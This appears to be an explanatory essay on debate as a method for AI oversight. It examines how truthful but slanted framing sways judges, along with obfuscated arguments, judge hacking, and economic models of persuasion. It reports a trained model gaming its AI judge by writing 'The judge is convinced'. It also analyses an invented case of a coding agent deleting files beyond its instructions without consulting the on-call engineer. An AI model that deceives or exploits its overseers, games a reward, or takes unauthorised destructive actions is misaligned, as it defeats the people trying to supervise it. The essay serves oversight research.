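# Slanted advocacy and the judge in debate-based AI oversight

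## How debate works and where framing enters the verdict

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner, and developers can use the verdict to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a debater who lied would lose because the opponent would expose the lie. But debaters can agree on every fact and still describe the facts in ways that favour different answers, and those descriptions may sway the judge.

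### The supervision problem

Developers commonly train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good output. For some tasks, such as sorting images, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as Irving and colleagues' example of a robot doing a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. For harder tasks, a person can do neither. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for raters who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers call the problem of correctly rewarding such work "scalable oversight".

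Random mistakes by raters do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over many ratings. Systematic errors, which lean the same way each time, are more serious. AISI lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. Collecting more ratings does not remove these errors, and a model in training can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

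### The protocol, turn by turn

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.

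"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of considerations about beaches, prices and weather. But if both debaters are strong, the line of argument they chose is evidence about the lines they passed over, and there are mathematical guarantees of this under idealised assumptions.

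The verdict then becomes the training reward. Both debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, as programs that learn Go do. Because human time is expensive, a separate model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the developer can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) put the reward step into practice by training a model on the verdicts of an AI judge.

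Debate-based oversight depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They also require that the judge have access to something that cannot itself be a lie. If two debaters argue over whether a coin landed heads and the judge never sees the coin, the debate is useless. When the relevant material is too large to show, the debaters reveal small, genuine pieces of it. In a prototype game, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel.

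### Consultancy, the comparison case

To measure what the opponent contributes to a debate, researchers need a baseline without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a baseline, called consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant has a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Each question was about a science-fiction story that the debaters and consultants could read but the judge could not, an arrangement known as information asymmetry. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. Consultants got twice those limits, which kept the amount of text per round equal.

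Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the system sometimes tries to mislead. Consultancy also resembles everyday chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In everyday use, though, nobody has told the chatbot to defend a wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) therefore also tests "open consultancy", in which the adviser picks its own answer.

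In the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that experimenters can count how often the correct answer wins. The debater with the correct answer is called the honest side, even if it exaggerates, leaves things out or uses slanted language.

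### What the proposers hoped and feared

Irving and colleagues saw debaters' freedom to choose their answers as a safeguard. Unlike a courtroom lawyer, who must defend the client, a debater can give up a bad answer before the debate starts. They hoped training would lead to a state where both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and where being convincing means "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship". To encourage this, they proposed telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has revealed it.

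Under the proposal, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, since otherwise every debate would have to cover every argument. Human judges may not follow this rule. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Irving and colleagues worried that the judge would still believe the convincing one. They also raised belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion matches one's existing beliefs, and conceded that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They saw no easy way to make debate less adversarial. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would require a definition of honesty that nobody has, and the two could collude on a consistent set of lies.

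*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that machine-learning experiments alone cannot show whether people judge debates well enough, and calls for measuring this directly. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier: a biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias may reach better verdicts than they could alone, but one who readily accepts whatever confirms the bias may end up worse off, because the debaters will learn to supply it. They suspected that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they called this only an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

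Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play all three roles. The experimenter must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. The debaters must also be skilled, because with randomly chosen debaters honesty might win only because the liars were out of practice, a weakness that a trained AI system would not keep. Adding judges does not always help, since a majority vote improves on judgements that are slightly better than chance but worsens those that are slightly below it. Irving and Askell also asked whether people judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones, and acknowledged that the reverse might be true. AISI's agenda still lists as an open problem whether people can tell which of two arguing models is correct. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026)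 found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical technique shifts human verdicts even when the underlying evidence stays the same, which is reason for concern.

### Factual content and framing

The factual content of an account is the set of claims in it that a source or a test can show to be true or false. Framing is everything else in the account that favours one side. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, which promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what to do. Framing requires neither falsehood nor intent, and people often do it without noticing. Psychologists call the deliberate kind paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines this as the active use of truthful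 statements to create a misleading impression, as distinct from stating falsehoods or passively leaving things out.

An invented example shows how much room this leaves. An AI coding agent, a program that edits and runs software on its own, repaired an online shop one night and deleted some files along the way. Two debaters argue over whether it took reasonable care. They agree on five facts, and the system's logs bear them out:

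1. A full disk had stopped the shop from taking orders, and the agent's task was to get it working again.
2. The agent's instructions allowed it to delete temporary files. They did not mention a folder named "old_exports".
3. The agent listed the contents of that folder and found no file that had changed in the past fourteen months.
4. Without contacting the engineer on call, the agent deleted all 312 files in the folder. The shop took orders again four minutes later.
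5. The nightly backup held 309 of the files. The other three are lost.

The debater arguing for negligence writes:

> The agent wiped out 312 of the company's files and never contacted the engineer on call. Its instructions let it delete temporary files and did not mention this folder. Three files are gone for good. They would still exist if the agent had left the folder alone.

The debater arguing for prudence writes:

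> With the shop unable to take orders, the agent looked before it acted. It found a folder that had not changed in fourteen months and cleared it. Orders resumed four minutes later. The backup preserved 99 per cent of the files, and a complete backup would have preserved them all.

Neither account contains a false sentence. The most obvious difference is loaded wording, which adds a verdict to a description. "Wiped out" and "cleared" both report a deletion, but a judge who adopts "wiped out" has accepted part of the conclusion along with the fact.

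The choice of which facts to include has more influence. The negligence account leaves out the outage and the agent's check of the folder, while the prudence account leaves out the engineer and the limits of the instructions. Entman holds that omissions may guide an audience as much as inclusions do. Debate has a clear advantage over consultancy here, because an opponent can supply the missing fact in one sentence. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Selection can still shape a debate's opening. Liu and colleagues had each debater begin by stating, without comment, true facts that suited its side, so the two openings differed only in which parts of the story they stressed.

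Even when the judge has all five facts, a writer can still slant an account through emphasis and order. Placing a fact well or repeating it makes it prominent. The negligence account gives the three lost files their own sentence, while the prudence account includes them in a percentage. The prudence account also opens with the outage, so the deletion seems like a response to an emergency. The negligence account opens with the deletion, so the outage will sound like an excuse if it comes up later. Psychologists call the pull of early information anchoring, and Liu and colleagues note that in legal cases an early hypothesis can dominate even when later evidence ought to shift the assessment.

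The closing sentences of the two accounts give different causes, and both are true. The three files would have survived if the agent had left the folder alone or if the backup had been complete, so the loss required both the agent's action and the incomplete backup. Each debater presents one of these conditions as what went wrong, and no log entry records which was "the" cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people's understanding of norms shapes their judgements about what caused an outcome, and people do tend to pick out the factor that broke a norm. So a debater who convinces the judge that the missing phone call was a breach will probably also convince the judge that the agent was the cause.

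Neither account contains cues of confidence or expertise, but a debater could easily add them. The prudence debater could call the deletion "filesystem remediation under storage exhaustion", which sounds expert but gives the judge no new information. Such cues can sometimes be informative, though. AISI observes that lay people can gauge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. A debater trained to win has an incentive to sound confident whichever answer it defends, so its confidence would not help the judge decide which answer is right.

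### Equivalent descriptions and different facts

Some of these techniques redescribe a single fact, and others direct attention to different facts. Political communication researchers call the first equivalence frames and the second emphasis frames (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). Equivalence frames are logically interchangeable descriptions, such as "309 of the 312 files survived" and "3 of the 312 files are lost". Emphasis frames concern different aspects of an issue, as when one politician discusses the moral consequences of homelessness and another discusses its cost to emergency services.

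Equivalent descriptions of the same options can lead people to make very different choices. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the alternative offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 people dying, 22 per cent chose it. Brugman adds, from later research, that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can hint at what the speaker thinks, so a listener who reacts to the wording is not always being irrational. That defence is weak in a debate with assigned answers, because the judge already knows which side each debater has to take.

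The distinction affects how experimenters can test a judge. If a verdict changes when "309 survived" becomes "3 are lost", the judge has made a mistake, and an experimenter can say so without knowing the right answer to the debate. The judge may have a good reason to change its verdict when one debater dwells on the outage and the other on the engineer, so an experimenter would have to settle how much each fact ought to count before calling that change a mistake.

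### Why a slanted account is hard to refute

Suppose the debater arguing negligence falsely claims that the agent never looked inside the folder. The opponent quotes the log entry showing that it did, and the judge reads the entry and rejects the claim. Debate works well here because it narrows the disagreement to a point that even a poorly informed judge can check. A debater who expects such a reply also has reason not to make the claim.

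The opponent can't quote anything to refute "wiped out", because the log shows that the agent deleted 312 files, as the sentence reports. The opponent can object that the phrase is unfair, or that the account gives too little weight to the outage, but these objections are interpretations too. The judge has to weigh them using the same judgment that the slanted account was influencing.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports this difficulty from tests with human debaters. Their protocol made the debaters narrow each round to a single disputed claim. A dishonest debater could respond with an argument whose claims were all correct but whose overall implication was misleading, which left the honest debater without a claim to attack. They therefore added a question to every round: given everything said so far, which answer is better? The honest debater can then dispute the implication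 directly, but the judge must still decide whether it is misleading, and a quotation may not settle that.

Sometimes another fact will settle the dispute. If the shop's rules required approval for any deletion outside the temporary folder, the debater arguing negligence could cite the rule, and the argument would again depend on something checkable. If the rules didn't cover such deletions, the debaters could quote all five facts correctly and the verdict would still depend on how the judge weighed them.

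## What the mathematics of debate assumes about the judge

The mathematical case for debate assumes a judge much simpler than a person. In most of the theory, the judge is a rule that returns "true" or "false" for a given statement, and researchers prove what two strong debaters can establish with its help. Their proofs show that a weak judge can settle enormous questions as long as it gets small ones right. But people's answers to small questions can depend on the wording, and most of the proofs don't account for that.

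### A weak judge and a very large question

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources it takes to solve them. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is much harder. PSPACE contains both classes and covers every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

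Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which debate gives the right answer, provided both debaters play perfectly. They model the judge as a function H that takes a statement and returns one bit. Alone, H can solve problems in P. If an AI system proposes a solution and H checks it, they can solve problems in NP. Adding an opponent extends the range further. Alice wins a two-move debate if she can make a statement such that H decides in her favor whatever Bob replies. Each extra move adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" to this condition, and conditions with polynomially many moves can express every problem in PSPACE.

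Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. She correctly reports four primes below 8 but reports three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks the part with the false count, and they continue until Alice is claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime. The judge only has to notice that 15 is divisible by 3. Forty halvings would reduce a range of about a trillion numbers to a single number in the same way.

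In this game, arithmetic guarantees that a lie is easier to refute than to sustain. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob can always trace the error to something the judge can check. Ordinary arguments have no such guarantee. The two accounts of the deleted files contained only true sentences, so an opponent who broke either one into parts would find only statements that the judge rightly accepts.

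The theorem also lets the mathematician choose an H that suits the problem, whereas a developer has to work with the judges available. H takes text as input, so the proof allows it to answer two wordings of the same question differently. Debate will then correctly compute what follows from those answers. If H judges an agent careless when it "wiped out" files but not when it "cleared" them, perfect play favours whichever debater can steer the argument to the helpful wording. The verdict is then no longer a reliable guide to what the agent did, even though the theorem still holds.

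Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because they do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. An opponent may also help for reasons largely unrelated to the theorem. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports an experiment in which consultancy with a fixed judge became less accurate as the AI system grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate was only slightly more accurate than pooling the same judge's answers over randomly masked images. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mostly limited exploitation of the judge, and that the complexity mechanism did not explain debate's advantage.

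### Debates made only of true facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge whose beliefs come in degrees. In their "feature debate", the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters can see the whole list. They announce their answers and then take turns revealing features, up to N each. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly on each revealed feature. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

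In this model, Kovařík and Carey consider only true statements, because the judge can check any one feature and a debater would lose once the opponent pointed out a lie. The debaters can therefore influence the judge only by choosing which features to reveal. Debate gives the right answer if the question depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone in their N turns. With fewer turns, the error can be large. For example, suppose the question is whether three coin tosses produced an odd number of heads, and each debater has two turns. One debater reveals two of the tosses, and the other uses both turns on irrelevant facts. The judge never learns the third toss, so an odd and an even number of heads remain equally likely.

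Wording cannot influence this judge, because a debater can only name a feature and give its value. The order in which features are revealed does not affect the judge's final estimate either. A debater can still mislead the judge by choosing which features to reveal, because the judge does not consider why one was revealed and not another. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that in some debates the judge may be so biased that no number of honest arguments would be enough. Feature debate avoids this by giving the judge the right initial beliefs.

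### When the debaters cannot find the flaw

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can find the false count at every step, which real debaters may not manage. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the problem of "obfuscated arguments", which Barnes raised in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into parts so that the flaw lies in a part that is easy to state but extremely hard to refute. For example, a simple claim about arithmetic might end up depending on whether some huge number is prime.

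Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob, who claims the argument fails, is right but has only a one in a thousand chance of picking out the bad step. A flawless judge would not help, because the judge will probably never see that step. Obfuscation differs from framing because an obfuscated argument contains an error that checking the right step would expose, while a slanted account may contain no false statement.

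In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced "doubly-efficient debate", in which the debaters also have limited computing power. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a version for uncertain human judgement. It represents people as a "stochastic oracle", which answers yes to a given question with a fixed probability, independently each time. The debaters, Alice and Bob, work through a long computation that includes some of these answers. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the record is a 1, and the bit is then set using a random number that both debaters help to generate. Bob can stop the debate at any point and accuse Alice of misstating a probability. The judge then samples the disputed step many times and compares the results with Alice's figure.

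Random human error is therefore manageable in principle, but only with a very large number of samples. The proof's constants depend on K, which measures how much the final answer changes when the oracle's probabilities change slightly. Even when K is 1, settling one dispute takes tens of millions of samples, because the judge must detect a discrepancy of one part in 600. If the disputed step is a human judgement, each sample requires a new human answer.

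This sampling measures how people respond to a question as worded. Suppose 70 per cent of people call the agent careless when the question uses "wiped out" and 50 per cent do when it uses "cleared". More samples would confirm both figures, and the protocol has no step for deciding which wording to trust. Holland and colleagues note that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, in what order and how to frame them.

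Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tackled obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks the subclaim where Bob's estimate seems most wrong and breaks it down further, until they reach a question simple enough for the human oracle. In the 1,000-step argument, Bob could rate every step 99.9 per cent likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37 per cent, so Bob can doubt the conclusion without having to say which step is false.

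An honest argument with the same structure would also be unstable. If Bob rated each step 99.99 per cent likely, the conclusion would come out at 90 per cent, so a tiny change in the estimates reverses the result. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly change that of the main claim. Guan and Hou list the other conditions: the claim must break down into questions the oracle can verify, Bob must respond optimally to Alice, and the oracle must be correct. An oracle that answers two equivalent wordings differently fails the last condition.

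Guan and Hou trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions, but the protocol failed to produce truthful reasoning. They replaced the human oracle with stronger AI models and took a majority vote over several checks.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits.

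This saves a lot of human time, but it makes the verdict depend on very few readings. If a judge had an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading each of the 23 bits, about one debate in five would contain a misreading. The theorem assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly, and it does not deal with wording because bits have no wording.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) also represents human judgement as an oracle with fixed yes-or-no answers. If Alice's main answer is wrong, the protocol catches the mistake with probability ρ<sup>−d</sup>, where d is the number of levels in the breakdown and ρ measures how easily changes to the lower answers overturn the ones above. If ρ is 2 and there are ten levels, the probability is about one in a thousand. Developers who want to allow more fragile arguments therefore have to use more computation to check them.

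### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving of AISI proposed a protocol that does not need the human oracle to be right every time. It separates the people, H, from the procedure that consults them, M. M is typically a huge tree of subquestions, with simple questions for people at the ends of its branches. Running M in full would give a safe answer but would be impractical, so the protocol uses debate to reach M's answer without running all of it. For each question, H gives a probability for every possible answer, which allows for human inconsistency.

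M would have to get around any systematic error in H by asking different questions. Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M and suggests starting from a weaker assumption: people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to reject the human answer. Formally, Bob supplies a classifier R that returns 1 for the questions in the set and 0 for all others.
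3. The set has to be small. On questions drawn from an agreed distribution, μ, R may return 1 at most a fraction ε of the time.
4. Whenever the debate puts a question to H and R returns 1, Bob may replace the human answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions. Bob can imitate the worst pattern of errors that the assumption allows, so an argument that survives Bob's changes also survives the mistakes people actually make.

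Bob cannot write out a decision for every possible question, because there are far too many. Irving suggested saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Developers would reset Cliff after every question to keep the answers consistent, and test Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that rejections are rare enough. Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid this.

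A harder problem is deciding what μ should be. One candidate is the natural distribution, the questions people normally face. Another is the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters put to people. Suppose people get 1 per cent of ordinary questions wrong. If debaters draw half their questions from that 1 per cent, people will be wrong half the time, even though their judgement is no worse. Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough to make the verdicts safe.

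Bob's allowance is hard to set here. If developers set it at 1 per cent of ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite the whole faulty group, which makes up half the answers in the debate. An honest Alice would then need an argument that still holds after losing half its human support. If they set it at 1 per cent of the debate's own questions, Bob can overwrite only a fiftieth of the faulty answers.

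Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, though they may not know the natural one. Measuring ε is harder. A reader of Irving's post asked how an experiment could reveal the error rate on questions with no known answers. One reply was to compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection is possible while the system remains useful, but not how often people are wrong. The reader also worried that if Bob sees the main question before choosing which answers to reject, he might be able to reject every relevant human answer within the permitted fraction, leaving Alice unable to prove anything.

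Slanted wording poses a similar difficulty, because H can respond differently to two descriptions of the same event. A debater trained to win has reason to look for descriptions that lead H to err. Bob can reject questions worded this way if they are rare under μ. But loaded words are common in everyday language, so a classifier that rejected every question containing them could easily use up a 1 per cent allowance.

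### A toy model of slant

The ε-error protocol treats a human answer as either right or wrong, but slant often just makes one verdict somewhat more likely. A toy model can show how much this matters, using illustrative numbers rather than experimental data.

Let p be the probability that the judge picks the honest side. The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when the two sides have equal chances and positive when the honest side is ahead. In the model:

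log-odds = evidence + honest side's slant − opponent's slant

If the evidence alone would give the honest side 70 per cent of verdicts, its log-odds of winning are about 0.85. If only the opponent slants its account and this shifts the log-odds by 0.35 in its favour, the honest side's log-odds fall to 0.50 and it wins about 62 per cent of the time. If both sides slant their accounts and each gains 0.35, the gains cancel and the honest side again wins 70 per cent of the time.

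| Honest side's win rate on the evidence alone | Only the opponent slants | Both slant equally |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 95% |
| 70% | 62% | 70% |
| 55% | 46% | 55% |

Slant has little effect when the evidence is overwhelming, but in a close case it can turn a small advantage into a disadvantage, as in the bottom row. If each judge is right 46 per cent of the time, adding more judges would make a majority verdict less likely to be correct.

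The model assumes that equal slants cancel in every debate. In practice, one side might find the better phrasing in one debate and the other side in the next. If a net advantage of 0.7 went to one side or the other at random, the honest side would win about 68 per cent of the time instead of 70, even though neither side had an advantage on average.

The model leaves out several other things. In the model, slant does not change the evidence, although a selective account can keep a fact from the judge altogether. Nor does the judge discount slant after noticing it or penalise a debater for exaggerating, and speaking first makes no difference. The amount of slant is fixed, whereas a debater in training would use more of it for as long as it helped. The two sides may also have unequal opportunities to slant their accounts, since some facts are easier to describe favourably for one answer than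 for the other.

### Systematic error and judge hacking

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched one for debate in 2025. According to Guan and Hou, the sketch proposes fine-tuning a pre-trained language model through a debate process that meets the theory's requirements. Irving has since written that the sketch points to systematic human error as a weak point.

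According to *Can we trust the judge*, the safety case suggests keeping Alice fixed while training Bob against her, which encourages Bob to look for flaws that a human judge might miss. This should help when the judge has overlooked a flaw and changes their mind once Bob points it out. It is less promising when the judge still makes the error after Bob has explained it. Bob is still rewarded for winning, so if the judge still favours Alice's wording, he gains nothing by objecting and may do better with a slanted description of his own.

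Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider AI systems that carry out safety research. Many of these tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people judge the results in systematically flawed ways. Bowkis and colleagues expect that training for human approval will concentrate the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. This resembles the steering problem in the ε-error protocol, where debaters move their questions into the faulty 1 per cent.

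They also argue that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose two test results each favour "safe" over "unsafe" by three to one. A judge who starts at even odds should be 90 per cent confident if the results are independent, but only 75 per cent confident if one repeats the other. In the second case, a debater could report both results accurately and still leave the judge 90 per cent confident. Checking each result separately would not reveal the mistake, because the judge makes it when combining them.

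*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) addresses deliberate exploitation of the judge. According to a summary of that paper in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. A crude form of judge hacking has already appeared in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model without an opponent learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

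Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that a judge be robust to the worst claims an adversary can reach. Good average accuracy does not ensure this. A judge could be right in 99 per cent of a fixed set of test debates and still be easy to exploit, because debaters trained to win would seek out the cases it gets wrong. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk, although voting does not remove a bias that most jurors share.

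## Economic models of rivals who interpret the same facts

Economists were studying competing advocates decades before anyone proposed debate between AI systems. In their models, even a naive decision-maker can reach the truth when rivals compete by disclosing facts. But when rivals offer competing interpretations of facts that everyone already has, the decision-maker may ignore the evidence altogether.

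### Rivals who disclose facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

A sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition. Suppose a car seller holds an inspection report that grades the car from A to E. A buyer who assumes the worst will treat a hidden report as an E, so every seller with a better grade gains by showing it. But the buyer must know that the report exists, what grades are possible and what the seller wants.

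A naive buyer reads nothing into silence, and adding a second seller may not help if both want to hide the same defect. Competition does help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a missing fact is about to cause a bad decision, someone stands to lose from it and will supply the fact. The decision-maker then needs much less prior knowledge and much less suspicion. This protection depends on three conditions:

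- The decision-maker can verify every disclosure.
- For any missing fact that would change the decision, at least one party knows it and wants it known.
- The decision-maker draws the right conclusion once the fact is out.

Kovařík and Carey's feature debate also relies on verification and correct updating. The third condition fails in the dispute over the deleted files. Once both sides have mentioned all five facts, they can only argue about what the facts mean.

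### Rivals who interpret facts

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, working paper 2019, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021) presents a theory of arguments over how to interpret the same facts. Everyone sees the same data, h. The receiver wants to know the state of the world, ω, such as how good an entrepreneur is, and starts with a prior, μ₀(ω), which gives the probability of each state before seeing the data. A persuader proposes a "model", m, which is a likelihood function, π<sub>m</sub>(h | ω), that gives the probability of the data in each possible state.

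The receiver scores a model by how probable it made the data that actually occurred:

Pr(h | m, μ₀) = Σ<sub>ω</sub> π<sub>m</sub>(h | ω) μ₀(ω)

Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this the model's fit. The receiver compares the proposed models with a default interpretation of its own, adopts the one with the best fit, and updates by Bayes' rule:

μ(ω | h, m) = π<sub>m</sub>(h | ω) μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | m, μ₀)

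The persuader cannot change the data or the prior, and the receiver makes no arithmetic mistakes. But the receiver cannot invent models, has no prior view about which models are plausible, and does not discount a model that benefits the persuader. It also ignores that the persuader chose the model after seeing the data.

Persuasion can still benefit such a receiver. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* divides the effect into two components. The information component is the value of replacing the receiver's default model with the true one, and the framing component is the change from replacing the true model with the persuader's. A patient who cannot read a test result may gain from a doctor's slanted explanation if they would otherwise ignore the result.

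### A false story that beats the true one

Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, and an investor wants to predict the sixth. In truth, a single probability of success, θ, governs all the companies. Before seeing the record, the investor considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The true model gives this exact sequence a probability of

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7 per cent,

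and a forecast of 4/7, or 57 per cent, for the sixth company.

A persuader who wants the investor to buy says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so a new and unrelated probability governs the later companies. Under this story, two failures followed by three successes had a probability of

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3 per cent.

The investor now counts only the three successes, which raises the forecast to 80 per cent. The record is five times as probable under the false story as under the true one, so the investor adopts the false story even after hearing the true one.

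Much of the persuader's advantage comes from choosing the date of the change after seeing the record. There are 32 possible records for five companies, and the true model gives a probability for each. A persuader who had to commit beforehand to a change after the second company would fit the record better than the true model 27 per cent of the time, while one who could pick any date afterwards would do so more than half the time.

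Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same pattern in *Good to Great*, a business book by Jim Collins about 11 companies he chose for their 15 years of exceptional share returns. In the 30 years of returns that Collins studied, a model in which the companies' prospects changed when the boom began fits eight times as well as one in which they stayed constant. With nearly 20 more years of data, it fits 25 per cent worse.

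### How far a story can move the receiver

A good fit limits how much a persuader can change the receiver's mind, because if a story m makes the data h unsurprising, the receiver has little reason to revise the prior. No likelihood can exceed 1, so Bayes' rule caps the receiver's final belief in any state ω at μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | m, μ₀). A winning story must also fit at least as well as the default, d, so the belief can never exceed μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | d, μ₀).

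For example, an investor thinks that 10 per cent of managed funds are good. By default, the investor also thinks that 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad funds have high past returns. Under these beliefs, a fund has a 30 per cent chance of high past returns, so no story about those returns can raise the investor's confidence that the fund is good above 10/30, or 33 per cent. If the investor buys only when that confidence is at least 50 per cent, the broker cannot persuade the investor to buy.

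The cap is loosest when the default explains the data badly. This can happen even when the default is true, because a true model of a very random process assigns a low probability to any particular record. Persuaders therefore have the most freedom in fields such as financial markets, where much of what happens is noise.

### What truth-tellers and opponents achieve

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main results on competition assume a receiver who is "maximally open to persuasion", meaning willing to consider any likelihood function at all. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it shows what the fit rule can prevent by itself. Here are the results for the entrepreneur's record:

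| Who interprets the record | Investor's forecast |
|---|---|
| Nobody disputes the true model | 57% |
| An optimist with any story, against someone who states the true model | up to 99% |
| An optimist with any story, against someone who will use a false explanation to get the investor to the right forecast | up to 76% |
| An optimist and a pessimist, both with any story | 50% |

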